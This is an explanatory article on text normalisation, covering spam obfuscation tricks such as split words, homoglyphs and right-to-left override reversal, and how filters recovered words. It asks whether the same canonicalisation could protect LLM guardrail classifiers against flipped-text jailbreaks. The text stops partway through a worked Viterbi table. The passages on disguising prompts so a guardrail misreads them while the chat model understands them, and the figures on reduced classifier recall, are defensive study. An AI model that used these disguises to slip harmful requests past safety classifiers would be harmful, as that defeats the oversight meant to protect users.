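# Obfuscated spam and flipped-text jailbreaks: can text normalisation protect LLM guardrails?

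## What is canonicalisation, and why would a spam filter or an LLM guardrail need it?

Canonicalisation is the conversion of every variant of a text into one standard version, the canonical form, so that software can treat the variants alike. For example, a program that puts every search query into lower case converts both "Garden" and "GARDEN" to "garden". Normalisation is a looser term for any rewriting of an input into a more standard form before a program classifies it. Engineers use both to counter obfuscation, which means changing how a text is written so that a filter misreads it but the intended reader still understands it.

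Email spammers took up obfuscation early, and people now use it on chatbots built on large language models (LLMs). In both cases, a filter reads a text, a second reader acts on it, and the author of the text gains if the two read it differently. The second reader is a person looking at an email on a screen in the case of spam, and the chat model, the LLM that answers the prompt, in the case of a chatbot.

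### Two filters and their second readers

*Email Spam Filtering* (Cormack, 2008), a review of the field, defines a spam filter as an automated technique that identifies spam to prevent its delivery. A content-based filter examines the message itself, whereas a blacklist uses the sender's address. Many content-based filters score each message and move those above a threshold to a quarantine folder that the user seldom opens.

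A filter can exploit the fact that spam has to carry a payload, such as a product name, a link or a telephone number, that the recipient can act on. Spammers therefore look for spellings that are, in Cormack's words, "readable by the human but appear benign to the computer". Cormack puts the necessary response at perhaps one recipient in ten thousand or fewer, so a disguise that puts off nearly everybody can still be profitable.

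A guardrail classifier is a chatbot's equivalent of a spam filter, a model separate from the chat model that labels a prompt or an answer as safe or unsafe. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a current example, trained on more than 1.19 million labelled samples and released in three sizes, the largest with 8 billion parameters. It adds a third label, "controversial", which an operator can count as unsafe (strict mode) or as safe (loose mode). According to *Defensive M2S* (2026), guardrails like this one, built from language models, have become the usual design since Llama Guard appeared in 2023.

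A guardrail should stop jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get a harmful answer that the system ought to refuse. According to Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) in *SoK*, a survey of guardrails, a jailbreak succeeds when the guardrail allows the prompt or the answer and the chat model still produces harmful content. If the guardrail would block the undisguised request, the attacker needs a disguise that the chat model can read but the guardrail cannot. Hong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a separate survey of 272 studies on prompt security, similarly describe obfuscation as exploiting the gap between what an LLM can comprehend and what surface-level filtering checks.

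That gap may be wider for chatbots than for email. A spammer's disguise has to be legible to a person at a glance, whereas a chat model can work through an encoding that no human would bother to decipher. But disguise also makes the model perform worse. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a paper on guardrails at the AI company Anthropic, measured this effect on Claude Opus 4, a chat model from 2025. The model correctly answered 74.2% of a set of hard science questions without disguise, but only 49% and 32.3% under two kinds of obfuscation. The difference between the two obfuscated scores worried them because it suggests that attackers can find disguises that impair the model less.

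Companies' release decisions now depend on filters like these. Eadicicco (2026) reported on November 30, in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models. According to WORLD's *Anthropic pauses widespread release of new advanced AI models* (2026), the pause lasts until the company has better internal systems for flagging harmful use.

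### Tokens, recall and the false-positive rate

A classifier first splits a text into units called tokens. In early spam filters, a token was a whole word, and the most common scheme was the "bag of words", which records how often each word occurs but not where.

Cormack uses an example to show how disguising a word affects a spam filter. Suppose "money" occurs in 100 spam messages and 5 legitimate ones in the filter's training data. The odds that a new message containing "money" is spam are then 100 to 5, or 20 to 1, which is a probability of about 95%. If a spammer writes "m0ney" with a zero, the filter treats it as a different token, one that appears in none of the training messages. Filters commonly add 1 to both counts to avoid dividing by zero, so the odds for "m0ney" are 1 to 1. The filter therefore loses all the evidence the word provided, even though the recipient still reads it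 as "money".

Language models process text as tokens, which may be words or fragments of words. An LLM-based guardrail therefore still receives a respelled word, but as an unfamiliar sequence of fragments.

Any such filter can be judged by its recall, the share of unwanted inputs it flags, and its false-positive rate, the share of harmless inputs it wrongly flags. Both are needed, since a filter that flags everything has perfect recall. Adjusting the threshold to catch more unwanted inputs also tends to flag more harmless ones. For that reason, Cunningham and colleagues began several of their tests by setting the threshold so that a classifier flagged 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chats. They then had people try to get past the classifier.

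*Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (2026) reports the recall of an LLM classifier on hostile prompts formatted as security logs. Recall was 25% when the prompts contained look-alike characters from other alphabets and 40% when they contained invisible ones. These figures show how far spelling alone can reduce recall, though the samples were tiny (20 prompts and 5, respectively). Adding a guardrail layer raised recall to 95% and 100%, but the layer was an extra LLM check instructed to watch for encoded text, so the gain is weak evidence about the effect of rewriting the text.

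Anthropic's first production classifiers refused an extra 0.38% of harmless queries, and Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports 0.05% for their successors. Even rates this low produce many false positives when jailbreaks are rare. If 100 out of a million prompts are jailbreaks, a guardrail with 95% recall catches 95 of them, but it also flags about 3,800 harmless prompts at the 0.38% rate, or about 500 at 0.05%. Any repair for disguised text has to keep false positives about this low, and it has to be fast. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) lists low compute use and low delay, relative to the chat model, among the basic requirements for a guardrail.

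### What a canonicaliser has to do

The textbook account of canonicalisation in security comes from work on web addresses and account names. Thaler (2013), in *Issues in Identifier Comparison for Security Purposes*, describes the usual procedure: convert each name to a canonical form, then test whether the results are identical. For text that someone may have disguised, the idea can be put exactly. Let T be a set of disguises, each of them a function t that turns a text x into a disguised text t(x). A function c is a canonicaliser for T if, for every text x and every t in T,

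c(t(x)) = c(x)  and  c(c(x)) = c(x).

The first equation means that c turns the plain text and all its disguised variants into the same string. The second means that applying c again changes nothing, because the text is already in canonical form.

These equations are necessary but far from sufficient. A function that deletes its whole input satisfies both. So does a function for reversed text that compares the input with its mirror image and keeps whichever comes first alphabetically. It maps "water the garden" and "nedrag eht retaw" to the same output, as required, but that output is "nedrag eht retaw", which a classifier trained on ordinary English can do little with. A useful canonicaliser must also leave ordinary text readable and keep texts with different meanings distinct.

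Canonicalisation can go wrong in two ways. Variants may stay distinct, because the disguise was not in T or because c handles it badly, and then the classifier gains nothing. Or c may merge or damage harmless texts. Deleting spaces to repair split words turns "now here" into "nowhere". Replacing Cyrillic letters with the Latin letters they resemble turns the Russian word "сор", meaning litter, into the English "cop". Thaler sorts the consequences by what a match leads to. When a match leads to refusal, as on a blocklist, a missed match lets an intruder through and a false match shuts out someone legitimate. Spam filters and guardrails also refuse what they match.

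Some of the damage follows from the definition. If T includes reversing the letters within words, then "was" is a disguised "saw", and c has to give both the same canonical form. No program can avoid this for single words. Whole sentences are easier, because reversing the words of an English sentence in this way hardly ever produces another English sentence, and the context shows which version the writer started from.

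Thaler adds that all parties must use the same canonicaliser, a requirement that bears directly on guardrails. In one example, a company's software treats "alice#stuff" as a complete account name, while an outside service ignores everything from the "#" onwards. A dishonest employee named Chuck registers "alice#stuff" at the company, receives a valid pass for it, and uses the pass to open Alice's account at the service. The attack works because the two systems read the name differently, though each follows its own rules consistently. The problem is worse for a guardrail and a chat model, because nobody has written down the rules by which a chat model turns odd spellings into meaning. Thaler calls identifiers "indefinite" when they have no single well-defined method of comparison, as with human names, and free text seems to fit this description too.

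### Five disguises of one sentence

The sentence "please water the garden tomorrow" has five words and 28 letters. The table shows five disguised forms of it and how many of the original words a word-by-word filter would still find in each.

| Disguise | Result | What stays intact | Words still found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters replaced | pl3ase w4ter the g4rden t0morrow | Word order, spaces, 24 of the 28 letters | 1 of 5 |
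| Words split by spaces | pl ease wa ter the gar den tomor row | Every letter, in the original order | 1 of 5 |
| All characters reversed | worromot nedrag eht retaw esaelp | Every letter and the grouping into words, in mirror image | 0 of 5 |
| Letters reversed within each word | esaelp retaw eht nedrag worromot | The letters of each word, and the order of the words | 0 of 5 |
| Word order reversed | tomorrow garden the water please | Every word | 5 of 5 |

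Whether a change disguises a message depends on the filter. A bag-of-words filter ignores word order, so it gives the last form exactly the same score as the original. In effect, it has a built-in canonicaliser for that one disguise. A filter that counts pairs of neighbouring words, as some spam filters do, finds none of the original four pairs ("please water", "water the" and so on) in the last form. An LLM-based guardrail also takes its tokens in order, so reversing the words changes its input.

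Undoing the first two disguises takes some guesswork. A "1" may stand for an "l" or an "i", and the split version contains "ease", "den" and "row", which are all real words. Flipped text, the last three forms in the table, loses no information. Applying the same flip twice restores the original text, and applying any two different flips gives the same result as the third. For example, reversing the letters within each word and then the order of the words reverses the whole sentence. The original and its three flips therefore form a closed set of four strings. A canonicaliser has to convert all four to the readable one, and the hard part is telling which of the four it has received.

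Guardrail builders have already adopted canonicalisation for other disguises. *ClawGuard* (2026), a framework for protecting LLM agents, removes tricks such as stray quotation marks from computer commands to get "a canonical form suitable for rule evaluation". *Reflex-Guard* (2026) decodes Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits, because encoded prompts otherwise look much like harmless ones to its classifier. The most thorough list is in *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026), which covers a defence against instructions hidden in the material that an LLM processes. Its rule engine replaces look-alike characters and digits standing in for letters, decodes seven encodings (reversed text is not one of them), and checks every pattern against four versions of the input.

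Can a guardrail convert flipped text back into a form its classifier can assess, without wrongly flagging or garbling the harmless prompts that make up nearly all of its traffic? If so, does the protection still work when attackers switch to a disguise its designers did not plan for?

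## How did reversed, split and respelled words get spam past filters?

In the early 2000s, a popular kind of spam filter used the words in a message to estimate the probability that it was spam. Spammers could therefore benefit from disguising the words most typical of spam, as long as recipients could still read them.

### How a naive Bayes filter weighs words

The usual method, naive Bayes, starts with the odds that a message is spam before the filter has looked at it (the prior odds). It then multiplies them by one ratio for each word:

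odds of spam = prior odds × r(word 1) × r(word 2) × …

Here r(word) is the share of spam messages that contain the word, divided by the share of legitimate messages that do. The method is "naive" because it treats words as independent pieces of evidence, even though words like "mortgage" and "lenders" tend to appear together.

Suppose "mortgage" is 50 times as likely to appear in a spam message as in a legitimate one, and the prior odds are even. The word raises the odds of spam to 50 to 1, a probability of 98%. If the spammer splits the word into "mort" and "gage", and neither fragment appeared in the filter's training data, each has a ratio of 1, like "m0ney" in Cormack's example, and the estimated probability of spam stays at 50%.

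Real messages contain many words, so a spammer has to decide how many to disguise. Say the message contains "mortgage" and "lenders", which are 50 and 20 times more likely to appear in spam, and "tomorrow", which is five times more likely to appear in legitimate email. The odds that the message is spam are then 50 × 20 ÷ 5, or 200 to 1, a probability of 99.5%. Disguising "mortgage" lowers the probability to 80%, and disguising "lenders" as well lowers it to 17%.

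The programmer Paul Graham built a filter of this kind and described it in *A Plan for Spam* (2002). It learned from about 4,000 spam messages and 4,000 legitimate ones, and gave each word a spam probability between .01 and .99. For a new message, it combined the fifteen word probabilities furthest from a neutral .5 and treated a result above .9 as spam. A word got .4 until it had appeared about five times, so a newly disguised word counted slightly in the message's favour. On Graham's own mail, the filter missed fewer than 5 spam messages in 1,000 and flagged no legitimate ones.

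Multiplication gives the same result in any order, so reversing the order of the words did not help spam get past a filter like this. Some filters did use word order. Graham's *So Far, So Good* (2003) mentions two, SpamProbe and CRM114, that already looked at patterns of several words.

### Split and respelled words

*The Spammers' Compendium* is a public catalogue of spammers' tricks. John Graham-Cumming, the author of the free spam filter POPFile, started it in January 2003, and the security publication Virus Bulletin has hosted it since 2008.

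In their 2004 paper *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters*, Wittel and Wu sorted such tricks into four main groups. Tokenization attacks, such as putting spaces inside a word, stop the filter from finding the right tokens. Wittel and Wu use "obfuscation" more narrowly than usual, to mean encodings and substituted letters. In weak statistical attacks, spammers add random words to a message to dilute the evidence that it is spam, while in strong ones they choose the added words carefully. According to Wittel and Wu, most spammers relied on the first two groups and did not attack the filter's statistics.

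The table shows seven ways to disguise "mortgage". The last column is based on a simple filter that reads the email's raw source and splits it at every character that isn't a letter or digit.

| Disguise | Stored in the email | What the recipient sees | Tokens the filter gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| HTML comment | `mort<!-- q7 -->gage` | mortgage | mort, q7, gage |
| Nonsense tag | `mort<zz9>gage` | mortgage | mort, zz9, gage |
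| Spaces or punctuation | `m*o*r*t*g*a*g*e` | m\*o\*r\*t\*g\*a\*g\*e | eight single letters |
| Digits for letters | `m0rtg4ge` | m0rtg4ge | m0rtg4ge |
| Misspelling | `motrgage` | motrgage | motrgage |
| Homoglyph | `mortgаge`, with a Cyrillic "а" | mortgаge | a new token that looks like "mortgage" |
| Partial reversal | `mort[override]egag[end]` | mortgage | mort, egag |

The first two exploit HTML, the markup language that many emails use for layout. An HTML comment is a note that mail programs do not display. They also skip tags they do not recognise. In his January 2003 talk *The Spammer's Compendium*, Graham-Cumming (2003) showed the word "millionaire" with a comment in the middle, and noted that an empty pair of bold tags would have the same effect. Fawcett, in *"In vivo" spam filtering*, reproduces a real message with meaningless tags inside "product", "recommended" and "ingredients".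 Another version used a missing image of zero width. Recipients still saw whole words, because the mail program joined the pieces before displaying them. These tricks also had no effect on a filter that skipped comments, as Graham's did from the start.

A trick that Graham-Cumming called "Slice and Dice" went further and cut the text into vertical strips. The spammer put each strip in its own column of an invisible table, in a fixed-width font. If the message was "water" with "plant" on the line below, one-letter columns would produce "wp al ta en rt" in the source. The mail program lined up the columns, and the recipient read across them as usual. In the real example, the columns were one to three characters wide.

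Splitting a word with spaces or punctuation is a cruder trick, because the recipient sees them too. Graham-Cumming's examples include "M O R T G A G E" and "F\*R\*E\*E". The pieces a filter ends up with depend on its rules for dividing text. Sharma and Lewis, in *Exploiting spammers' tactics of obfuscations for better corporate level spam filtering*, cite the spelling "m_o_r_t_g-a-g-e". Graham's 2002 rules count a hyphen as part of a word but not an underscore, so they would divide it into "m", "o", "r", "t" and "g-a-g-e".

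Respelling alters a word without splitting it, as in "m0ney". Graham-Cumming found spam that replaced letters with digits, as in "V1DE0 T4PE", and added accents to English words, as in "Fántástìç". Sharma and Lewis mention a spelling of "Viagra" in which a backslash and a slash form the V. Misspelling relies on people's ability to read a word whose inner letters are out of order. A homoglyph is a character that looks like another but has a different code. The Cyrillic "а" looks the same as the Latin "a", so people read the word normally, but software that compares codes finds no match.

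These methods can generate new spellings almost without limit. If each of the eight letters in "mortgage" has two possible substitutes, the word can be spelled 6,561 (3^8) ways. Sharma and Lewis point out that a learning filter has to add each spelling to its vocabulary after it appears in spam, so the filter always lags behind.

Graham argued that such disguises did not help spammers much. By August 2003, Graham's filter gave "Viagra" a spam probability of .9848 and "V1agra" one of .9998. Those are odds of about 65 to 1 and 5,000 to 1, and the disguised word scores higher because hardly anyone but a spammer writes it. Even a lone letter S in the subject line had reached .9427. A disguise therefore works only while it is new, and afterwards it makes the message easier to catch. These figures come only from Graham's own mail, though. Because Graham wrote about spam, legitimate messages to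 Graham often mentioned Viagra, which lowered the plain word's score and widened the gap.

### Reversed text

Unicode, the standard that assigns a code to every character, includes controls for text direction because Hebrew and Arabic run from right to left. Spammers who reversed text used one of these controls, an invisible character called the right-to-left override (U+202E). It makes software display the text after it in reverse order, until another invisible character (U+202C) ends the effect. If a spammer stores the letters of a word backwards and puts an override in front of them, the mail program reverses them again and the recipient sees ordinary text.

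Virus Bulletin's *About Face* (2005), a Spammers' Compendium entry dated 14 February 2005, records this trick with the example "Your Bank Card Linking", in which only a few letters are reversed. In the source, "Bank" is written as "B", a right-to-left override, "na", the mark that ends the override, and "k". A filter that splits words at the invisible characters gets "B", "na" and "k", and one that deletes them gets "Bnak".

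Four days later, *Neci Fhsi* (2005), a post on the personal blog A nearly impenetrable thicket of geekitude, described a phishing email that posed as a message from Barclays, a British bank, to trick people into giving up their login details. The sender had labelled the email with an older character set that does not contain the override, so the mail program Thunderbird ignored the codes and displayed the letters in their stored order, with "Dear" appearing as "Dera".

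A similar email circulated in April. Batchelder (2005), in *Phishing fun with Unicode*, found that Internet Explorer displayed it correctly but Firefox did not. In Firefox it began "Tsih eamil was setn by the Balcrays svreer", which most people can still puzzle out. The disguise thus depended on the program displaying the reversed letters in the right order; otherwise, readers saw misspelled words.

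A spammer could also vary the trick easily. The April message stores "Barclays" in three forms, with "arc" reversed in one, "rcl" in another and "arcla" in the third. An eight-letter word has 28 stretches of two or more letters, and a spammer's software can reverse a different one each time. Short words such as "was", "by" and "the" appear unchanged in the message.

The trick returned in a wave of phishing emails in November 2005. On 14 November, Harvey (2005) reported several of them on a security mailing list in *Phishing attack. Basic encoding*. The reversed characters seemed to be chosen at random, and Harvey called the method a simple but effective way past filters that look for known strings. *Strange phishing/spam e-mails*, from DShield, a site that collects reports of online attacks, describes messages that asked recipients to prove that "real people" had registered their accounts.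 The site's analysts suspected that the spammers wanted recipients to solve sign-up CAPTCHAs for them, so that they could open webmail accounts in bulk. The analysts explained the reversed letters as an attack on Bayesian filters, whose databases would fill with odd tokens while the spammers kept changing the letter groupings.

In both phases, someone predicted that the trick would be easy to catch. The blogger who received the February message thought the override code would give such emails away, since English messages rarely need it. A reader of Batchelder's page expected the trick to fool a learning filter only once. These predictions are plausible, but they depend on the filter treating the code as a token. The "About Face" email wrote the override as an HTML code containing the number 8238. The filter Graham described in 2002 would have discarded that number because it ignored tokens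 made up only of digits. Flipped text typed into a chatbot need not contain an override, so a guardrail cannot rely on finding one.

In August 2014, Brian Bebeau, a researcher at the security company Trustwave, found a phishing email that reversed whole sentences. LevelBlue's *Stupid Spammer Tricks*, Trustwave's account of the case, shows that the source contained "remotsuc raeD" for "Dear customer" and "woleb knil eht no kcilc" for "click on the link below". The mail program displayed both normally. The 2005 emails had left many short words intact, but this method changed every word except palindromes and also reversed their order. A filter searching for known words or phrases would therefore not have found them. LevelBlue thinks content filters probably missed the reversed phrases, but it does not report a test.

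Grooten (2014), in *Left-to-right override makes a return in spam*, linked the case to the 2005 entry and thought its use of full sentences was different enough to justify updating that entry. Despite the headline, the character that turns "remotsuc raeD" into "Dear customer" is the right-to-left override. Grooten notes that spam filters by then looked at far more than a message's content, so unreadable text no longer guaranteed that a message would get through.

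The right-to-left override has lasted longest in file names. LevelBlue describes a 2011 case in which a program named "Invcod.exe" appeared as "Invexe.doc", as if it were a harmless document. Krebs on Security (2023) reported a phishing attachment that Windows displayed as "lme.pdf", although its real name was "fdp.eml", a saved email. According to a person quoted in the article, Microsoft Office 365 did not catch the message even with all its detections turned on.

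### How common the tricks were, and how well they worked

*Novelty, Trends and Questions* (Graham-Cumming, 2004) gives the best figures on how often spammers used disguises. It analysed 28 million spam messages that Sophos, a security company, collected at decoy addresses from July 2003 to April 2004. About 80% contained some kind of trick, and about 20% used simple ones such as spaces, punctuation or accents within words. The 80% overstates how often spammers disguised words, because it includes other tricks, such as hiding innocent words in white text on a white background. Over those months, the share of messages with HTML comments fell and the share with no tricks rose.

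Geoff Hulten of Microsoft reported a similar figure for disguised words in a study of spam sent to Hotmail, the company's webmail service. Word obscuring had risen to 20% in 2004, and the average number of tricks per message had risen from 1.33 to 1.73 in about a year, according to conference notes published by Apache (2004), the foundation behind the filter SpamAssassin.

The variety of tricks also grew. By August 2006, Graham-Cumming had collected 55 distinct tricks from real spam, including reversed text (*SPUTR*, 2006). The Sophos and Hotmail figures predate reversed text's entry in the Compendium, so they don't show how common it became.

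Figures like these measure how often spammers tried a disguise, not how often it worked. The evidence that reversed text got past filters is anecdotal. One reader of Batchelder's page had received the Barclays email and was surprised that Gmail's filter hadn't caught it.

Wittel and Wu measured a loss of detection, but only for added words. They trained two filters on 3,000 spam messages and 3,000 legitimate ones, then added random words to a short advertisement that both filters caught, making 1,000 versions for each number of added words. CRM114 caught every version. With 50 common English words added, SpamBayes labelled only 16 of the 1,000 versions as spam and the rest as "unsure". With 100, it labelled none as spam and passed 943 as legitimate. Training it on the original advertisement reduced that number only to 735.

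Critics questioned even this result. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) reports the criticism that the test emails had minimal headers. Headers contain sender and routing details, and most Bayesian filters draw much of their evidence from them. On the SpamBayes developers' mailing list, one participant argued that the filter should have ignored most of the added words, because common words score close to neutral. Meyer (2004), in *Wittel/Wu article on statistical attacks*, suspected that the filter's training was partly to blame. Wittel and Wu thought that most of the simpler tricks, including split words, did not work, because they left traces that rarely occur in legitimate email.

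## How did spam filters recover the words that readers saw?

The simplest fix was to process each message as a mail program does, so that the filter examined the text the recipient would see. This did not help with words that still looked odd on the screen, such as "m0ney". Filter authors wrote patterns that matched such spellings, and researchers built models to infer the intended word.

### Following the mail program

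Mail programs often encode a message before sending it. In Base64, "water" becomes "d2F0ZXI=". Quoted-printable, the other common encoding, can write any character as an equals sign and a two-digit code, so "w=61ter" also means "water". The recipient's program decodes the message, works out which character set the sender used, and then interprets the HTML. A filter has to take the same steps in the same order, because it cannot find an HTML tag that is still in Base64.

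SpamAssassin, a free filter, adds up points from many rules and by default marks a message as spam if the total reaches 5. By August 2003, it offered rule writers two versions of each message. Brennan (2003) explained to another administrator, in *Looking for an example of obfuscated HTML*, that after decoding, "body" rules apply to the text without HTML tags and "rawbody" rules to the text with them. SpamAssassin also replaces every run of spaces and line breaks in the body text with a single space and tests each paragraph as one line, so a phrase that continues on the next line still matches.

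According to a developer's note in SpamAssassin's code for handling HTML, the output needs fixing only where it differs from what people see in their mail programs. The code stores comments separately, ignores unknown tags and joins the remaining pieces, so `mort<!-- q7 -->gage` becomes "mortgage". It also counts the places where a tag interrupts a word, so the filter can still use the obfuscation as evidence after removing it.

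The same code marks text as invisible if its colour differs from the background by less than 12 on a brightness-weighted scale that runs to about 191. It also marks text as invisible if the font is tiny or the HTML hides it. Other parts of the filter can then process the visible and invisible text separately, which helps against spam that hides innocent words in white text on a white background.

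SpamAssassin puts a space at each table cell but does not work out where the columns appear on the screen. Graham-Cumming's "Slice and Dice" trick, which cuts a message into vertical strips, therefore leaves the filter with strips of letters. To read across the strips, the filter would need to lay out the page as a browser does.

### Putting override text back in order

The right-to-left override also changes what the recipient sees, but here the filter can calculate the result exactly. The Unicode Consortium (2025) publishes the procedure for ordering characters in text that mixes writing directions, and programs that conform to the Unicode standard must display characters in that order.

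The procedure gives each character a level. Ordinary English text in an English paragraph has level 0, and an override raises the characters between it and its closing mark to level 1. The program then reverses each unbroken run of level-1 characters. If directions are nested, it works down from the highest level to the lowest odd one, and at each step it reverses every unbroken run of characters at the current level or above.

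The 2005 email stored "Bank" as "B", an override, "na", the end mark and "k". The levels of the four letters are 0, 1, 1 and 0. Reversing the only level-1 run, "na", gives "an", so the result is "Bank". A filter that follows the procedure gets the displayed word without a dictionary or guessing.

Deleting the two control characters is easier, but it leaves "Bnak" and removes the only sign of which letters to reverse. The mistake is understandable, because under the Unicode Consortium's rules, programs should ignore these characters when they compare texts or divide them into words. That is sensible for ordinary text, which is stored in the order it is read, but override spam stores letters in a different order from the one shown on the screen.

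A correct repair has to do more than reverse the string. Brackets in right-to-left text appear as their mirror images, so a filter has to swap "(" and ")". If an accented "e" is stored as a plain "e" followed by a separate accent, the filter has to keep the accent on the "e". Line breaks also matter, because programs wrap the text into lines before reversing each line. If the stored text is an override followed by "worromot nedrag eht retaw esaelp", it appears on one line as "please water the garden tomorrow". In a narrow window that breaks the line after "nedrag", the reader sees "garden tomorrow" above "please water the". The standard does not fix the width of a line, so a filter has to assume one. Treating each paragraph as a single line gives the sentence the sender most likely intended.

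HTML can also reverse text without any override character, through the tag `<bdo dir="rtl">` or certain style settings. The Unicode Consortium therefore advises that programs that convert marked-up text to plain text should insert the equivalent control characters to preserve the text's order. SpamAssassin recognises `<bdo>` as a genuine tag but ignores the direction it sets, so the reversed words stay reversed in its plain text.

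Some defenders flag the trick instead of undoing it. A rule in Sublime Security's *HTML* (2025), written for the company's email filter, looks for markup that forces text to run from right to left and reports a message with three or more instances, a threshold meant to limit false positives. Genuine uses are rare, since the Unicode Consortium recommends overrides only for special cases, such as part numbers that mix English letters, digits and Hebrew. But one override can reverse a whole paragraph, so the number of overrides doesn't reliably show how much text the sender has reversed.

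### Patterns that tolerate odd spellings

Displaying a message as the mail program does won't turn "v1@gra" into "viagra", because the recipient sees "v1@gra" too. SpamAssassin's ReplaceTags plugin makes it easier to write regular expressions, or text patterns, that match such words. For example, the pattern `[a@]` matches either "a" or "@", and the plugin lets a rule writer define `<A>` as an abbreviation for it and reuse it in every rule.

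The rule for "viagra" in SpamAssassin's *ReplaceTags configuration* is

`/(?!viagra)<V><I><A><G><R><A>/i`

The six tags stand for the six letters, each with its look-alikes. The manual for SpamAssassin gives short sample lists that show how they work:

| Tag | What it matches in the manual's example |
|---|---|
| `<V>` | v, u, or a backslash followed by a slash |
| `<I>` | i, l, y, 1, !, ?, a vertical bar, or an accented i |
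| `<A>` | a or @ |
| `<G>` | g or k |
| `<R>` | r or 3 |

For "v1@gra", the filter matches the "v" with `<V>`, the "1" with `<I>`, the "@" with `<A>`, and the last three letters with themselves. One short rule covers hundreds of spellings, including ones that no spammer has used yet. The final `i` makes the filter ignore whether letters are capital or small.

The part in brackets at the front, `(?!viagra)`, is a "negative look-ahead", which cancels the match if the next six letters are exactly "viagra". The rule therefore matches "v1@gra" but not "Viagra". Its official description is "Attempt to obfuscate words in spam", and it adds points for the disguise itself. As Graham's figures for "Viagra" and "V1agra" showed, a disguise can be stronger evidence of spam than the plain word.

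The filter recognises the disguised forms of one chosen word in the original text. It never produces a corrected text that its other rules could use, so this is not strictly normalisation.

Other rules also allow for split words. The one for "mortgage" permits one punctuation mark or space between letters and lets each letter appear once or twice. The table shows how this rule handles the spammers' disguises of the word after a filter has rendered the HTML and applied any override.

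| Disguise | Text after rendering | Does the pattern match? |
|---|---|---|
| HTML comment or nonsense tag | mortgage | No, but the word is plain again |
| Override with some letters reversed | mortgage | No, but the word is plain again |
| Punctuation between letters | m\*o\*r\*t\*g\*a\*g\*e | Yes |
| Digits for letters | m0rtg4ge | No: the list for O has 0, but the list for A lacks 4 |
| Letters out of order | motrgage | No |
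| Cyrillic "а" | mortgаge | Yes |

Adding "4" to the list for A would fix the first of the two real misses. A longer list would not fix the second, "motrgage", because the tags have to match in a fixed order. The spelling that Sharma and Lewis cite, "m_o_r_t_g-a-g-e", also gets through, because regular expressions count an underscore as part of a word and the rule allows only non-word characters in the gaps.

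Rule writers extended the lists over time. In 2012, a user complained in SpamAssassin's *Spam filter bypass using homograph letters* that a message about money passed the filter once look-alikes replaced its ordinary letters. The current list for A contains dozens of characters, including the Greek alpha and the Cyrillic "а".

Longer lists produce more accidental matches, and SpamAssassin's rule writers added exemptions where they anticipated them. The "credit" rule exempts "kredit" and "crédit", the normal spellings in some other languages. The "million" rule exempts the Spanish "millón", and the "medication" rule the Dutch "medicatie". The "prices" rule exempts "price" without the "s", which a comment in the file describes as deliberate. The likely reason is that the rule allows gaps between letters, so without the shorter exemption it would match the "price s" in "price so low" as "prices"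 with a space in it.

Each rule covers one word, so somebody has to choose the words, write the exemptions and monitor the processing load. The developers switched off three rules in 2019, partly because they used too much processor time. Rules can also miss disguised words. In *Spam Deobfuscation using a Hidden Markov Model*, Lee and Ng tested CMOScript, a program that generates patterns for SpamAssassin, on twelve disguised words from real spam. The patterns missed six, most of which had added or missing letters.

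### A model of how spammers respell words

Lee and Ng's alternative, from 2005, recovers the intended text for any word in a dictionary. It uses a hidden Markov model, a statistical model that treats observed data as the output of a sequence of hidden states. Here, the hidden states are the letters of the words the spammer intended, and the output is the characters in the email. Decoding finds the sequence of letters most likely to have produced those characters.

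Lee and Ng arranged the dictionary's 45,475 English words as a tree. Words that begin with the same letters share states, so "act", "actor", "action" and "actress" all start with the states for "a", "c" and "t". The whole tree therefore has only 110,919 states, about 2.4 per word. The model begins each word at the root and returns there when the word ends, so it can also find word boundaries in a line with misplaced spaces.

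From a state inside a word, the model can do one of three things, with these probabilities:

stay in the same state: 1 − η

move to a following letter: η × f(next) / f(current)

end the word: η × h(current) / f(current)

Staying in a state produces an extra character, as in "mort\*gage", so a lower η (eta) means more insertions. The quantity f is the total frequency of all words that share the letters so far, and h is the frequency of the word that ends exactly there. Lee and Ng counted both in a large collection of emails, so common words start out more probable. Suppose the only words that begin with "act" are "act" (20 occurrences), "actor" (30) and "action" (50). After the "t", the model ends the word with probability 0.2η, moves to the "o" of "actor" with probability 0.3η, and moves to the "i" of "action" with probability 0.5η.

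To allow for missing letters, the model can also move without emitting a character. It does so with probability ε (epsilon), which multiplies the probabilities above, and emits a character with probability 1 − ε. Lee and Ng did not let the model skip the first letter of a word, because a chain of silent moves could then form a loop. They report that the model can usually still identify a word with a missing first letter from its other letters.

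The model also needs the probability that a spammer writes character O for letter X, such as "0" for "o". Lee and Ng had 160 lines of spam in which they had marked the intended letters by hand. That was too little to count every pairing, since the model distinguishes 70 characters, and spammers keep finding new ones. They therefore calculated the probability from measures of similarity:

P(O | X) = exp(λ₁s₁(O, X) + λ₂s₂(O, X) + …) / Z

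Each s measures one kind of similarity, and each λ (lambda) is a weight learned from the marked lines. Z is the sum of the top line over all possible characters, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. One measure is whether O and X are the same character. Two compare the characters' shapes as images, one of them pixel by pixel. Another records whether two letters sound alike, as "d" and "t" do, and two more deal with spaces and punctuation. The model can give "<" a higher probability than ">" as a substitute for "c", because "<" looks more like a "c", even if neither substitution appears in the training lines.

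Inserted characters have their own distribution, which depends only on whether the character is a letter, a digit or a punctuation mark. When the model stays in a state, it mixes that distribution with the one above, because spammers insert both meaningless characters and repeated letters, as in "viaaagra".

### Decoding "l0\*an"

The probability of a path through the tree is the product of the probabilities of its moves and of the characters it emits. Trying every path would take far too long, so Lee and Ng used the Viterbi algorithm, which reads one character at a time and keeps only the most probable path into each state. It can discard the others because any continuation would multiply the probabilities of all paths into that state by the same numbers.

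As an example with invented numbers, suppose a dictionary contains only "loan", with 60% of occurrences, and "lean", with 40%. Let η be 0.9. The example leaves out missing letters. Spammers write "0" for "o" with probability 0.05 and for "e" with probability 0.0005. An inserted character is an asterisk with probability 0.05, and "a" and "n" appear as themselves with probability 0.9. Both words begin with "l", so each path has a score of 1 million after that letter.

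| Character read | Step on the "loan" path | Score for "loan" | Score for "lean" |
|---|---|---|---|
| l | Start at "l" | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
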